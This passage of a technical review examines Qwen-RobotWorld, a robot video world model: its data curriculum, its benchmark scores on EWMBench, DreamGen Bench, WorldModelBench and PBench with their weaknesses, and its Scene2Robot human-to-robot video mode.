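2. The team adds more footage from wrist cameras and external cameras.
3. The model generates two to four synchronized views at once.
4. The team adds difficult and scarce material, such as pouring, folding, two-handed work and long tasks.

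The team keeps general video in every batch throughout training because networks tend to lose old skills when they train only on new material. The team does not say how long each phase lasts.

Manipulation makes up about 97 percent of the embodied clips but about 90 percent of the embodied samples drawn in training, because the team draws the other clips more often. If driving and navigation account for the whole remaining tenth of the samples, each of their clips is drawn about three times as often as a manipulation clip.

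Alibaba Cloud labels the fourth phase "complex cross-domain". This may mean that the model trains on driving and navigation mainly at the end, after most of its learning about grasping.

### Whether the domains help one another

The team trained no version of Qwen-RobotWorld with a domain removed, so Alibaba Cloud's claim that the domains reinforce one another is untested for this model. Driving footage could plausibly teach the model about depth, because near objects shift more than distant ones as the camera moves, and depth also matters when a robot arm reaches for a cup. But added footage can also take up capacity and training time that the model needs for other things.

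*Learning the 4D World through Point Trajectory Forecasting* (2026) tests the effect of mixing domains on a model from other developers, which predicts video together with the paths of points in 3D. The researchers trained it on simulated scenes, robot recordings and general video, then left out one source at a time. Without the robot recordings, a standard measure of video error rose by 18.2 percent on real robot footage. Without the general video, it rose by 12.2 percent on general real-world footage. Each source helped its own domain most, but leaving out any of them made the results worse on every test. This is good evidence that mixing can help, although leaving out a source also reduces the total amount of data.

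*Cosmos 3* (2026), Nvidia's report on a newer generation of its world models, tested pairs of domains. The model trained either on the target domain alone for 2,000 steps or on an even mix of that domain and another for 4,000, so it saw the target domain equally often in both cases. Adding driving footage raised the PSNR for predicting camera motion from 11.96 to 12.82. Adding footage from one robot arm raised it almost as much, by 0.79, and improved predictions for a different arm by 1.39. First-person human video improved predictions for a humanoid-robot dataset by only 0.13, and two small robot datasets showed smaller or mixed gains.

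These models took numerical actions instead of sentences, and the paired runs had twice as many training steps in total. The researchers' summary also does not mention that driving footage improved predictions for robot arms. Another experiment in *Cosmos 3* suggests that much of the benefit is faster learning early on. After 500 steps of training on a new robot task, a policy built on the model with mixed action training succeeded in 24.6 percent of attempts, while one built on a model without it never succeeded. After 2,000 steps, the success rates were 97.4 and 95.2 percent.

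The most direct test of driving against robot tasks comes from *MiMo-Embodied* (2025), a report by the electronics company Xiaomi on a vision-language model. This model answers questions about images and does not generate video. The researchers compared average scores after training on different data:

| Training | Robot-related tasks | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.7 | 32.7 |
| Robot-related data only | 57.4 | 32.3 |
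| Driving data only | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Both, mixed together | 59.2 | 55.2 |
| Both, in several stages | 63.7 | 63.4 |

Training on driving data alone made the model worse at robot-related tasks. Mixing driving data with robot-related data helped a little on those tasks, but the model's driving score fell by 2.2 points. Training in stages gave the best results on both robot-related tasks and driving. This is encouraging for the Qwen team's curriculum, but the staged version also went through reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers), so the order of the data may not explain its better results.

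Together, these experiments make some transfer between domains likely, especially between similar ones such as two robot arms. They give less reason to expect that driving footage improves Qwen-RobotWorld's video of robots handling objects such as cups, since driving and navigation together make up only about 2 percent of its clips. It is more plausible that other footage helps with indoor navigation. The model had only 5.8 hours of low-resolution simulation for that task, so it must have learned what real corridors look like mostly from other footage. The team could measure this benefit by training a second model on the navigation episodes alone and comparing the two on the same routes.

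## Benchmark scores and how far they can be trusted

The Qwen team tested Qwen-RobotWorld on four public benchmarks. In each of them, a model gets a starting image and an instruction, and software scores the video it generates. No robot is involved. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* gives these totals:

| Benchmark | Scale | Qwen-RobotWorld | Rank | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWMBench | Sum of eight metrics | 4.60 | 1st of 11 | LVP 4.05 |
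| DreamGen Bench | 0 to 6 | 4.952 | 1st of 6 | LVP 4.758 |
| WorldModelBench | 0 to 10 | 8.99 | 3rd of 11 | Wan2.6 9.27, Cosmos 8.94 |
| PBench | 0 to 1 | 0.804 | 4th of 11 | Veo 3 0.827, Cosmos 0.802 |

The team claims first place among open-source models on the last two benchmarks. Qwen-RobotWorld beats the open models in the comparison, but its own weights are not public. The team also produced or collected all of these scores itself.

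### EWMBench

*EWMBench* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from AgiBot-World, a large public collection of robot recordings. The tasks include taking toast out of a toaster, pouring water and hanging up a showerhead. A model receives the start of a recording and generates the rest, and software compares the result with what the real robot did. The original test had 100 recordings of ten tasks, but the Qwen team used a version with 21 recordings of seven tasks.

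The total is a plain sum of eight metrics:

| Metric | What it measures | Qwen-RobotWorld | LVP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene consistency | Whether the background, objects and robot stay the same | 0.914 | 0.880 | +0.035 |
| HSD | The largest distance between the generated and real gripper paths | 0.566 | 0.425 | +0.141 |
| nDTW | Whether the path has the right shape and order, with some freedom in timing | 0.671 | 0.623 | +0.048 |
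| Dyn | Whether speeds and accelerations match | 0.343 | 0.043 | +0.300 |
| Diversity | How much a model's videos of the same task differ | 0.011 | 0.009 | +0.002 |
| BLEU | Whether an automatic caption of the video matches the instruction | 0.208 | 0.218 | −0.010 |
| CLIP | Whether an automatic list of steps matches the real ones | 0.883 | 0.900 | −0.016 |
| Logic | Absence of impossible events | 1.000 | 0.952 | +0.048 |

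Dyn alone accounts for 55 percent of Qwen-RobotWorld's lead. Hu and colleagues define it as:

Dyn = 0.007 · VR / W(v) + 0.003 · AR / W(a)

W(v) is the Wasserstein distance between the speeds in the generated video and in the recording, which is roughly how far one set of speeds would have to shift to match the other. VR is the smaller of the two speed ranges divided by the larger. W(a) and AR are the same quantities for acceleration. The constants 0.007 and 0.003 set the scale of Dyn, and so how much it counts in the total. Halving them would shrink Qwen-RobotWorld's lead from 0.55 to 0.40 without any change in the videos.

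Qwen-RobotWorld would still rank first without Dyn, by about 0.25. Its first place among the tested models is therefore fairly solid, but the size of its lead depends on an arbitrary choice.

LVP's scores also suggest that its arm may follow roughly the right path at the wrong pace. Its nDTW is nearly as good as Qwen-RobotWorld's, but its Dyn is close to zero. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues, repeating frames in a video raised nDTW and lowered Dyn. The wrong pace would matter a lot when training a policy that learns speeds from the video, but less when a person wants to see where the arm will go.

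The gap between the logic scores of 1.00 and 0.952 probably reflects three failed videos at most. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026), a paper on making generated video more physically plausible, reruns EWMBench on the same 21 recordings, with three videos per recording. One model in that rerun scores 0.921, which is 58 out of 63, so each video apparently passes or fails. LVP's 0.952 would then mean that it failed on one video in 21, or three in 63.

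Veo 3 and Sora 2 both have a logic score of 0.9474, which is 18 out of 19 and cannot come from 21 or 63 videos. The Qwen team may have scored some models on fewer videos, perhaps because commercial services refused some of the prompts. The team's row for Cosmos is identical to the one Hu and colleagues published in 2025, so its scores are for a first-generation Cosmos model on the larger set of recordings.

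#### Familiarity with the robot

Qwen-RobotWorld also trained on AgiBot-World. The Qwen team does not describe removing the test recordings from its training data, so the data may include some of them. Even if it doesn't, training on the same robots helps: Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the video generator LTX on the robot's domain raised its score from 2.97 to 4.55. This gain of 1.58 is almost three times Qwen-RobotWorld's lead over LVP.

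The best model in Hu and colleagues' table, a fine-tuned version of EnerVerse, scored 4.70. Qwen-RobotWorld scored 4.60, but the scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of recordings. The Qwen team did not include EnerVerse in its comparison. Qwen-RobotWorld's first place in that comparison therefore shows that it imitates this kind of robot better than ten other models, most of them general generators or models with unknown exposure to AgiBot-World, but not how well it would do with an unfamiliar arm.

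#### What the gripper's path leaves out

The motion metrics track the gripper's position in the picture. Hu and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes show the gripper closing on nothing. In such a video, the gripper can follow an almost perfect path but leave a piece of toast in the toaster, for example, and only the metrics that rely on a language model's description of the video could catch the mistake. Scene consistency has a similar weakness because a video in which nothing moves scores well. OpenSora, which often generated still videos, scored 0.921, slightly above Qwen-RobotWorld.

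The benchmark also has each model generate three videos per recording and keeps the one whose gripper path is closest to the real one. This favours models whose output varies a lot between attempts. Qwen-RobotWorld produces nearly the same video each time, so it probably gains little, and its motion scores should be close to those from a single attempt.

### DreamGen Bench

*DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how well video models adapt to a particular robot. The Qwen team used the part with GR1, a humanoid made by Fourier. That part has 50 starting images with new objects, 47 with new behaviours and 30 with new surroundings.

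Each video gets two scores. For instruction following, Qwen2.5-VL decides whether the robot completed the task, yes or no. For physics, Jang and colleagues average the verdicts of two judges, Qwen2.5-VL and VideoCon-Physics, a model trained to rate physical plausibility. Adding up the three groups of images gives a maximum of 3 for each score:

| Model | Instruction following | Physics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
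| Qwen-RobotWorld | 2.503 | 2.449 | 4.952 |
| LVP | 2.490 | 2.268 | 4.758 |
| WoW | 2.371 | 2.357 | 4.728 |
| GigaWorld | 2.669 | 1.547 | 4.216 |
| Cosmos, fine-tuned | 1.996 | 2.133 | 4.129 |
| Vidar | 2.024 | 1.317 | 3.341 |

Qwen-RobotWorld ranks first on physics and second on instruction following, behind GigaWorld. GigaWorld finishes fourth overall because its physics score is so low. The robot in its videos may well put the cup on the shelf as instructed, but in a way that the judges find implausible. Almost all of Qwen-RobotWorld's lead over LVP also comes from physics.

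These differences amount to only a few videos. GigaWorld leads by about four videos out of 30 in new surroundings and by two or three out of 47 with new behaviours. Qwen-RobotWorld leads by about one video out of 50 with new objects. A second run with different random noise could easily change several of these results.

The scores also depend on who runs the test. For the fine-tuned Cosmos model, two of the six scores in the Qwen team's table match those of Jang and colleagues, and the other four are higher. These four increases add 0.26 to the model's total, more than Qwen-RobotWorld's lead of 0.19 over LVP. The team does not explain the differences, but it may have used another version of the model or of the judges.

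Some labels in Jang and colleagues' table are probably wrong. For every fine-tuned model, the physics score equals the average of two other columns, labeled as instruction-following scores from Qwen2.5-VL and from humans. For Cosmos with new objects, these are 62 and 84 percent, and the physics score is 73. This contradicts the description in the text.

As with EWMBench, training on footage of the robot greatly affects the scores. According to the same table, Wan 2.1 as released followed 2 percent of the instructions involving new objects, and 58 percent after training on 100 recordings of GR1. The Qwen team marks only Cosmos as fine-tuned and does not say how much GR1 footage the other models were trained on. The team's own training data includes a dataset from Fourier.

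### WorldModelBench

The 350 prompts in *WorldModelBench* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) come from seven areas, including driving, industry, nature and animation, and only 50 are about robots. A video can earn up to 3 points for following the instruction, 2 for visual quality and 5 for obeying five physical laws. A small vision-language model scores the videos. It is from outside the Qwen family, and Li and colleagues trained it on 67,000 human labels.

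Two general video generators, Alibaba's own Wan2.6 (9.27) and Veo 3 (9.25), score higher than Qwen-RobotWorld (8.99) on this benchmark. Cosmos (8.94) and Sora 2 (8.93) score slightly lower.

The last three are effectively tied. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports that the same model's total varies between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.14. The judge adds further error. Li and colleagues found that its totals differ from human ones by 4.1 percent on average, or about 0.37 points for a model that scores near 9. The judge scores nearly every model too high, so some of this error cancels out when models are compared, but not all of it. Human voters put the official version of Mochi 0.29 points ahead of Runway, while the judge had them 0.03 apart.

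Qwen-RobotWorld and Cosmos also have similar totals but different strengths. Qwen-RobotWorld scores 0.19 points higher on following instructions and 0.08 higher on physics, but 0.22 lower on visual quality. The first two probably matter more to a robotics laboratory.

#### The "perfect" physics scores

The Qwen team emphasizes that its model has perfect scores on four of the five physical laws. The scores of the other models put this in perspective:

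| Law | Range across all 11 models | Qwen-RobotWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Objects do not start moving by themselves | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Liquids flow naturally | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects obey gravity | 0.98 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solid objects keep their shape and size | 0.48 to 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Objects do not pass through each other | 0.69 to 1.00 | 0.94 |

Every model does almost perfectly on the first three laws, so those scores are little help in judging any of them. Qwen-RobotWorld's score of 1.00 for keeping shape is more impressive. Only Kling matches it, while Cosmos scores 0.92 and Veo 3 scores 0.89. This is the best numerical support for the team's claim that objects in the model's videos do not deform, although it doesn't show that the language model is the reason.

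The weakest score, 0.94, concerns objects passing through each other, which matters a lot for grasping. It means the judge flagged this in about 21 of the 350 videos. Sora 2 and LVP do slightly better, with 0.95.

People may still find mistakes in videos that this judge scores as perfect. For an earlier version of Kling, human voters gave 4.59 out of 5 on physics, while the judge gave 4.81. A model can also score well on physics by showing very little, since a cup that never leaves the table breaks no physical law. The newer Kling in the Qwen team's table has a perfect 5.00 on physics but the lowest score of all for following instructions, 1.59 out of 3.

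### PBench

Nvidia's PBench averages two scores. The quality score combines eight measures of how the video looks, such as smoothness of motion, sharpness and aesthetic appeal. The domain score is how often Qwen2.5-VL correctly answers questions about what happens in the video. The questions cover driving, robots, industry, physics, people and common sense. *PAI-Bench* (2025), a benchmark with the same two-part scoring, uses five or six questions per video.

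| Model | Quality | Domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | 0.771 | 0.882 | 0.827 |
| Kling | 0.768 | 0.874 | 0.821 |
| Sora 2 | 0.769 | 0.841 | 0.805 |
| Qwen-RobotWorld | 0.751 | 0.857 | 0.804 |
| Cosmos | 0.763 | 0.840 | 0.802 |

A difference of 0.002 between Qwen-RobotWorld and Cosmos is too small to mean anything. Qwen-RobotWorld does better on the domain score, where it comes third. That score is also more relevant to robots than aesthetic appeal, on which Qwen-RobotWorld has the lowest score of all 11 models.

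The team attributes the weaker picture quality to the model's lower resolution, which it says is fully sufficient for controlling robots. That may be true, but the team does not test the claim. It also reports only one domain score for all six areas, so readers cannot tell how well the model did on the robot videos.

### When the judge is part of the model

Qwen2.5-VL encodes the instructions inside Qwen-RobotWorld, generated the captions for the general training videos, and is used to score two of the benchmarks. On PBench, it determines half of the overall score. On DreamGen Bench, it determines three quarters of the total if the Qwen team followed the original scoring, since it supplies all of the instruction-following score and half of the physics score.

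The captions are the more serious concern. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL cannot distinguish a cup standing on a shelf from one floating just above it. It would have captioned both as "a cup on a shelf" in the training data, so Qwen-RobotWorld would have learned that either result is acceptable. Qwen2.5-VL would also accept both when acting as the judge. A model trained on captions from another source might make different mistakes, which Qwen2.5-VL would be more likely to detect.

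Its role as the text encoder could have a smaller effect. If an instruction is ambiguous, the generator and the judge may interpret it the same way, even where a person would interpret it differently.

GigaWorld beats Qwen-RobotWorld on DreamGen Bench's instruction-following score, which comes entirely from Qwen2.5-VL, so any advantage from the overlap was not enough to put Qwen-RobotWorld ahead. The overlap could still have helped, because Qwen-RobotWorld might have scored even lower with another judge. Other developers may also have used Qwen2.5-VL to write captions, in which case they would benefit too.

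The overlap also can't explain Qwen-RobotWorld's lead on EWMBench, because about nine tenths of that lead comes from the three motion metrics, which software calculates from the gripper's path without a language model. The overlap doesn't apply to WorldModelBench either, since its judge is unrelated to Qwen2.5-VL.

The choice of judge can change a ranking. Jang and colleagues had both GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL score the same videos of new behaviours. GPT-4o scored the fine-tuned Wan 2.1 higher than the fine-tuned Cosmos, by 72 to 60 percent, while Qwen2.5-VL scored Cosmos higher, by 62 to 55 percent. They acknowledge that their automatic judges sometimes hallucinate, especially about physics. The Qwen team could settle much of the question by having an unrelated model, or people, rescore its existing videos.

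### A stricter test of contact

Newer benchmarks test more closely what happens when a robot touches something. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) introduced one with 300 robot tasks. The researchers argue that general vision-language models miss many physical errors because these are often brief and occupy a small part of the picture. They therefore collected more than 12,000 human ratings and trained a dedicated judge model on most of them. On the ratings held back from training, it agreed with people better than GPT-6 Astra did.

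The judge scores each video 1 or 0 on seven checks. One is whether objects move because the robot touches them, so a video fails it if a cup rises while the gripper closes on empty air. Another looks for errors in support and motion, such as objects that hover or fall too slowly. Unlike EWMBench, WorldPhy does not compare videos with a recording, so a model loses no points for generating a different path that works equally well.

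Chu and colleagues tested 13 models, including these:

| Model | Contact | Support and motion | Instruction following | Total out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 6.60 |
| MiniMax H3 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 6.56 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 6.55 |
| Wan2.2, 14 billion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 6.26 |
| Cosmos 3 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 4.93 |
| WoW | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 4.76 |

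Every model scored lowest on contact and support. Each model's scores on the two were nearly identical, so the judge may be counting one failure twice. For example, a cup that rises without being held breaks both rules. Even so, the best models got contact wrong in about one video out of seven.

Qwen-RobotWorld was not among the 13, but the results still bear on its scores. In the Qwen team's table for WorldModelBench, WoW has a perfect score for gravity and for objects not moving by themselves. In WorldPhy, a version of WoW fails the check on support and motion in 45 percent of videos. The prompts differ, and the versions of WoW may too, but the gap is very large. Qwen-RobotWorld's own perfect scores on the same two laws are therefore very weak evidence that it handles contact correctly.

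The ranking also conflicts with the Qwen team's view that general video generators are weaker at contact than specialized robot models. Kling, MiniMax and Seedance lead, and Cosmos 3 and WoW are far behind. Some of this gap may reflect the judge's training, which used videos from MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.0 and a small version of Cosmos 3. But Kling came first, and according to Chu and colleagues' list of examples, the judge had not trained on its videos. General generators have also improved since the Qwen team made its comparison.

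Twelve of the 13 models also did worse with grippers than with robot hands, and seven scored lowest with wrist cameras. Qwen-RobotWorld was built for this kind of video. The Qwen team trained it on many wrist-camera videos, which may help, but none of its four benchmark tables gives a separate score for that view.

### WorldArena

WorldArena is a public competition for robot world models. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (Rui Chen, Xiangxiang Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes its video-quality track, which uses tasks from the RoboTwin simulator. The Qwen team's own RoboTwin-IF test is based on the same simulator. The track's score, from 0 to 100, is the average of 15 metrics covering picture quality, motion, depth, the gripper's path and how well the robot interacts with objects.

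In August 2026, DreamX-Phi led the 31 entries in the second version of the competition with 60.65. Among the models the Qwen team used for comparison, WoW scored 52.10, GigaWorld 48.06 and Vidar 47.13. These three ranked in the same order on DreamGen Bench. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* does not list Qwen-RobotWorld, but the paper shows only the top three entries and selected others.

The competition's results also suggest that a model may produce less accurate paths if its only instructions are sentences. For the first version, *DreamX-Phi 1.0* lists the scores of two variants of Nvidia's Cosmos-Predict 2.5, one controlled by text and one by the robot's movements. Their overall scores were close, at 55.93 and 57.83. The text variant had much better picture quality and was slightly better at interacting with objects, but it scored 11.60 for path accuracy, compared with 27.49 for the other variant. Qwen-RobotWorld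 also takes only sentences, so it would probably lose points on this metric too, although its training on RoboTwin recordings might help.

WorldArena also shows how much a total score can depend on the scoring rules. In the first version, DreamX-Phi scored 100 for the amount of motion and 76.88 overall. The organizers then capped three motion metrics at the values measured in real recordings, so that extra movement no longer earned extra points. In the second version, the same model scored 5.81 for the amount of motion. The test set also changed, but the change in this metric accounts for more than a third of the drop in the total score.

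### Outside scores and newer models

No outside group appears to have published a score for Qwen-RobotWorld on any of these benchmarks. Without the weights or a public service, other researchers can't generate the videos needed to score it.

Newer models have been tested, though mostly under different conditions. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* reports results for Cosmos 3 Nano, a model with 16 billion parameters. Its eight EWMBench scores add up to 3.95 on the same 21 recordings, or 4.16 with an add-on that gives the generator a forecast from another network. Both totals are below Qwen-RobotWorld's 4.60, but neither version was adapted to the benchmark's robots. On WorldModelBench, Cosmos 3 Nano scores 8.13 alone and 8.83 with the add-on, again below Qwen-RobotWorld.

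These comparisons are less certain than they look. In the same paper, a Cosmos 2.5 model with 2 billion parameters scores 8.12 on WorldModelBench, while the Qwen team reports 8.94 for a Cosmos model of unstated size. Model size, prompts and settings could all contribute to this difference of about 0.8, which is much larger than the gaps between most of the leading models.

The newer results most comparable to Qwen-RobotWorld's PBench score use PAI-Bench. *Cosmos 3* describes a version with 1,044 prompts, 107 of them about robots. *Kairos* (2026), a report on a family of robot world models, gives a score of 82.57 out of 100 for a 4-billion-parameter model on the robot prompts alone. Qwen-RobotWorld's score of 0.804, or 80.4 out of 100, covers all six areas, so the two scores do not show which model is better with robots.

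The Qwen team could make a fair comparison possible without releasing the model by publishing the videos it generated for the four benchmarks. Other researchers could then score them with WorldPhy's judge, check each grasp by eye and see whether the ranking holds.

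## What the example videos show, including human-to-robot transfer

Besides the four benchmarks, the Qwen team presents a few dozen example videos as rows of still frames. The videos show abilities that the benchmarks barely test, such as turning a video of human hands into one of a robot.

The examples do not show how often the model succeeds, because the team chose them and does not say how, or how many attempts each one took. The stills also leave out much of the motion. Many of the rows have five frames, so if a clip lasts five seconds, more than a second passes between frames. A cup could jump into the gripper in that time without the jump appearing in any still.

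### Changing one word

The team tests how well the model follows instructions with three pairs of videos. Both videos in a pair start from the same image, and their instructions differ in one keyword. The keyword names the object in the first pair, the destination in the second and the action in the third. With two cups on a table, for example, the instructions could be "pick up the red cup" and "pick up the blue cup". According to the team, the video matches the changed word every time.

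Keeping the starting scene fixed is a good design choice, because if the scene changed along with the instruction, nobody could tell which had caused a different result. The benchmark *RoboInF* (2026), which tests how faithfully robots follow instructions, also does this.

Robot models sometimes ignore their instructions. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict video and robot movements together. One of them, OpenWAM, succeeded in 5.1 percent of attempts on a benchmark whose instructions depart from what the model had learned to do in each scene. The model represented the requested object internally, but a learned preference for another object outweighed it. Amplifying the signal for the requested object, without retraining, raised success on a set of picking tasks from 3.8 to 53.0 percent. Qwen-RobotWorld may be more or less prone to this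 problem because, unlike the models studied, it does not take in text through cross-attention.

The Qwen team's three pairs of videos show that the words can steer the video, but three pairs are too few to show how reliably. A model that follows the changed word 37 percent of the time would get three randomly chosen pairs right about once in 20 tries, and the team does not say it chose these pairs at random. It also does not say whether both videos in a pair started from the same noise, so the noise could account for some of the difference. With two cups on the table, a model that picked one at random would match both instructions a quarter of the time.

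Two more examples use harder instructions that involve several steps or an abstract goal. The final frame is not enough to judge success on such tasks. *RoboInF*, for example, includes a task in which a robot has to press switches in a given order, but pressing them in the wrong order leads to the same final state.

### One instruction for four robots

In another set of examples, the team gives the same instruction to four kinds of robot: a single arm with a gripper, a two-armed system, a humanoid and a dexterous hand. The team concludes that this validates language as a universal way of specifying actions.

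The examples show that a user can get a video without robot-specific commands. But the starting image already contains the robot, so the model only has to continue with the body in the picture. The examples don't show whether the real robots could carry out the movements, which the team could test by converting each video into joint movements and running them.

The remaining manipulation examples show a robot moving fruit, retrieving a bowl, folding cloth and exchanging an object with a person. The team also shows the fruit task from three cameras at once.

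### Four tasks on a humanoid

The team compares Qwen-RobotWorld with two other models, LVP and Cosmos2.5-14B, on four tasks for the G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. The robot has to insert a component into a housing, wipe a stain off a table, put three pieces of fruit on plates of matching colours and clean a whiteboard.

According to the team, LVP more often leaves a task unfinished, while Cosmos follows the instruction less closely in complex cases. The team says its own model matches objects and actions to the instruction more consistently, but gives no counts for these comparisons.

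The scores on DreamGen Bench, which also uses a humanoid, support only part of this account. A fine-tuned Cosmos model scored clearly lower than Qwen-RobotWorld on following instructions, but LVP scored almost the same as Qwen-RobotWorld. LVP could also have left tasks unfinished because its clips were shorter, since a robot that wipes a stain for three seconds removes less of it than one that wipes for five, but the team does not give the clip lengths.

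The conditions were not fully equal either. The team states that all three models had the same starting images, prompt and camera layout, but in the stain-wiping task, Qwen-RobotWorld's video is labeled multi-view and the rivals' videos single-view. Extra cameras give a model more information, but may leave fewer pixels for each view. The single-view videos also provide no evidence of whether the rivals would keep several views consistent.

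The team calls the comparison zero-shot, but the model may have trained on footage of the G1, in which case only the tasks were new. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026) lists the G1 among the robots in RoboCOIN, a public dataset that the team also used for Qwen-RobotWorld.

### RoboTwin-IF

The Qwen team developed RoboTwin-IF to test how well policies follow instructions ("IF" stands for "instruction following"). A policy fine-tuned on a narrow set of scenes can learn to perform the usual action for each scene regardless of the instruction. RoboTwin-IF presents the same or similar scenes with different instructions, in wordings that the team held back from training. It has five groups of tasks in the RoboTwin simulator. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of Qwen-RobotManip and π0.5, a policy from Physical Intelligence.

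| Task group | What the robot must get right | π0.5 | Qwen-RobotManip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-Diverse-Object | Which of four objects to lift | 44 | 79 |
| Place-Relative | Which object to put beside or on top of another | 20 | 57 |
| Operate-Mic-Drawer | Opening a drawer with one arm and putting a microphone in it with the other | 15 | 42 |
| Operate-Stapler | Whether to press the stapler or move it onto a pad | 92 | 90 |
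| Operate-Tabletop | Whether to ring a bell, press a stapler or pick something up | 66 | 93 |

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* reports average scores of 49.6 for π0.5 and 72.2 for Qwen-RobotManip. The Qwen-RobotManip average is correct, but π0.5's five scores average 47.4.

Scoring a policy is simple because the simulator records which object moved. A video model produces only pictures, so a person or another program has to decide what happened in them. The Qwen team describes no procedure for doing this with Qwen-RobotWorld. The team mentions a "quantitative RoboTwin-IF finding" for the model but gives no number, and neither does Alibaba Cloud's summary. The only RoboTwin-IF scores in the two technical reports are for policies, not video.

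The examples are a selection of cases, with ten frames each. The team describes them as zero-shot but acknowledges that the training data included a small amount of RoboTwin material. So the model had been trained on images in the simulator's style, and perhaps on its robots and objects, though apparently not on these tasks. This makes the examples weak evidence of how the model performs in unfamiliar settings.

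Ji and colleagues gave the name RoboTwin-IF to a different benchmark, also based on RoboTwin, so scores from the two are not comparable.

### How Scene2Robot works

Scene2Robot is the team's name for the mode that turns a video of human hands into a video of a robot doing the same task. It uses the same network as ordinary generation, but holds two whole videos fixed instead of one photo. The input has three segments of equal length:

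1. **Scene:** the human video with the hands masked out, which shows the room and the objects.
2. **Robot:** a simulated robot performing the motion, which shows the arm's shape and path.
3. **Output:** random noise, which the network turns into the final video.

The same weights process all three segments, but only the third counts towards the loss. The first two stay at timestep 0, like the photo in ordinary generation.

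Each segment has its own range of time positions. If the ranges follow one another and each segment has F latent frames, frame k of the output is at position 2F + k, the matching robot frame is at F + k, and the matching scene frame is at k. Each output frame is therefore always F positions from its robot frame and 2F from its scene frame. Rotary position encoding makes attention depend on distance, so the network can learn to look up the right robot and scene frames for each output frame.

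Holding two videos fixed uses much of the network's capacity. If the limit of 48,360 video tokens covers all three segments, each gets 16,120. At 832 by 480 pixels, that is enough for 10 latent frames, or about 1.5 seconds of video at 24 frames per second. Halving the width and height raises this to about 6.7 seconds.

### How the team made the paired videos

To learn this, the network needs matching videos of a scene, a simulated robot and the finished result. The team made two sets.

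The first set starts from first-person recordings of people working with both hands. A program estimates the 3D positions of the hand joints using MANO, a standard digital hand model, then converts the hand's movement into a path for a robot gripper (retargeting). Another program erases the hands and fills the gap with plausible background (inpainting). Finally, the physics simulator MuJoCo calculates the joint angles that would move a robot's gripper along the path and draws the robot into the cleaned scene. The team did this with 14 robot arms. Each recording yields four matching videos: the original, the scene without hands, the robot alone and the robot in the scene. The last three presumably serve as the three segments. Qwen-RobotManip's training data come from a similar process.

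A robot drawn this way looks pasted in because MuJoCo's simple rendering leaves out the room's lighting, the shadows the arm would cast and the reflections on its surface. A network trained only on such videos would learn to reproduce the same pasted-in look.

The second set addresses this with about 80,000 episodes that pair a plain rendering with a realistic one. The realistic versions come from InternData-A1, a public dataset made with Nvidia's Isaac Sim, a simulator that computes light and shadow. The team rendered the same movements again in MuJoCo from the same viewpoint, without lighting effects. The two versions differ only in appearance, so the network can learn to turn one into the other. This set covers four robots, from a single arm to a humanoid, and tasks such as picking up objects and opening hinged ones.

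The first set puts simulated robots into real scenes, and the second is simulated throughout, so neither has footage of a real robot as its target. The model has to learn what real robots look like from its other training clips.

### What Scene2Robot leaves for the model to predict

In this mode, the simulation supplies the robot's motion, and the masked video supplies most of the objects' motion. If a person lifts a red cup, the masked video still shows the cup rising, except for the parts the hand covered. The model has to fill in those parts, place the arm correctly in front of or behind the cup, and add light and shadow. The team describes this task as a video editing problem, and it is closer to that than to predicting the future.

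The result can therefore look right even if the grasp would fail, because the cup rises in the generated video as it did in the person's hand, whether or not a two-fingered gripper could have held it. Calculating joint angles ensures that the gripper reaches the right places, but not that its grip is firm enough. The team could test how well the model represents contact by shifting the simulated gripper five centimetres to the side. If the cup still rose, the model would be copying its motion from the human video.

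*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) describes a related method that also retargets human hand motion to a robot and renders the result, but then requires the model to predict how the scene responds. The model can get this response wrong, so its videos show more about what it has learned about physics.

The Qwen team shows Scene2Robot examples for eight robots, with five frames each. It says the videos preserve the purpose of the human demonstration while adapting the motion to each robot's joints, but the retargeting program and the simulator do that adapting before the model starts. The examples are evidence that the model renders convincingly. That could still be very useful for making training data, since the simulator also supplies the joint angles that a policy needs to learn from.

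### A scored test of human-to-robot video

*H2R-Bench* (Rong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for human-to-robot transfer. It pairs each of 120 first-person videos with two target robots, one with a gripper and one with a dexterous hand, for 240 cases. Three multimodal language models judge whether the generated video reaches the goal, includes the necessary actions, shows working contact and contains the right robot. Software measures general video quality separately.

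Qwen-RobotWorld was not among the 11 models they tested. These are some of the results for the gripper:

| Model | Goal | Contact | Right robot | Video quality | Total out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.725 | 0.776 | 0.768 | 0.793 | 77.3 |
| Mitty | 0.581 | 0.598 | 0.585 | 0.732 | 61.5 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.725 | 0.533 | 0.100 | 0.783 | 49.6 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 0.535 | 0.184 | 0.005 | 0.806 | 30.0 |

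Video quality is a poor guide to whether the transfer worked. HunyuanVideo has the best video quality of all 11 models but the lowest total score, and across the whole benchmark the rank correlation between the two was only 0.14. Veo reaches the goal as often as Seedance, but usually without the right robot, for instance because human hands remain in the picture.

In the main test, the models had only a written description of the target robot. Scene2Robot receives a video of that robot, so it would probably do well at showing the right one. Its contact score would be more informative.

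### Driving and indoor navigation

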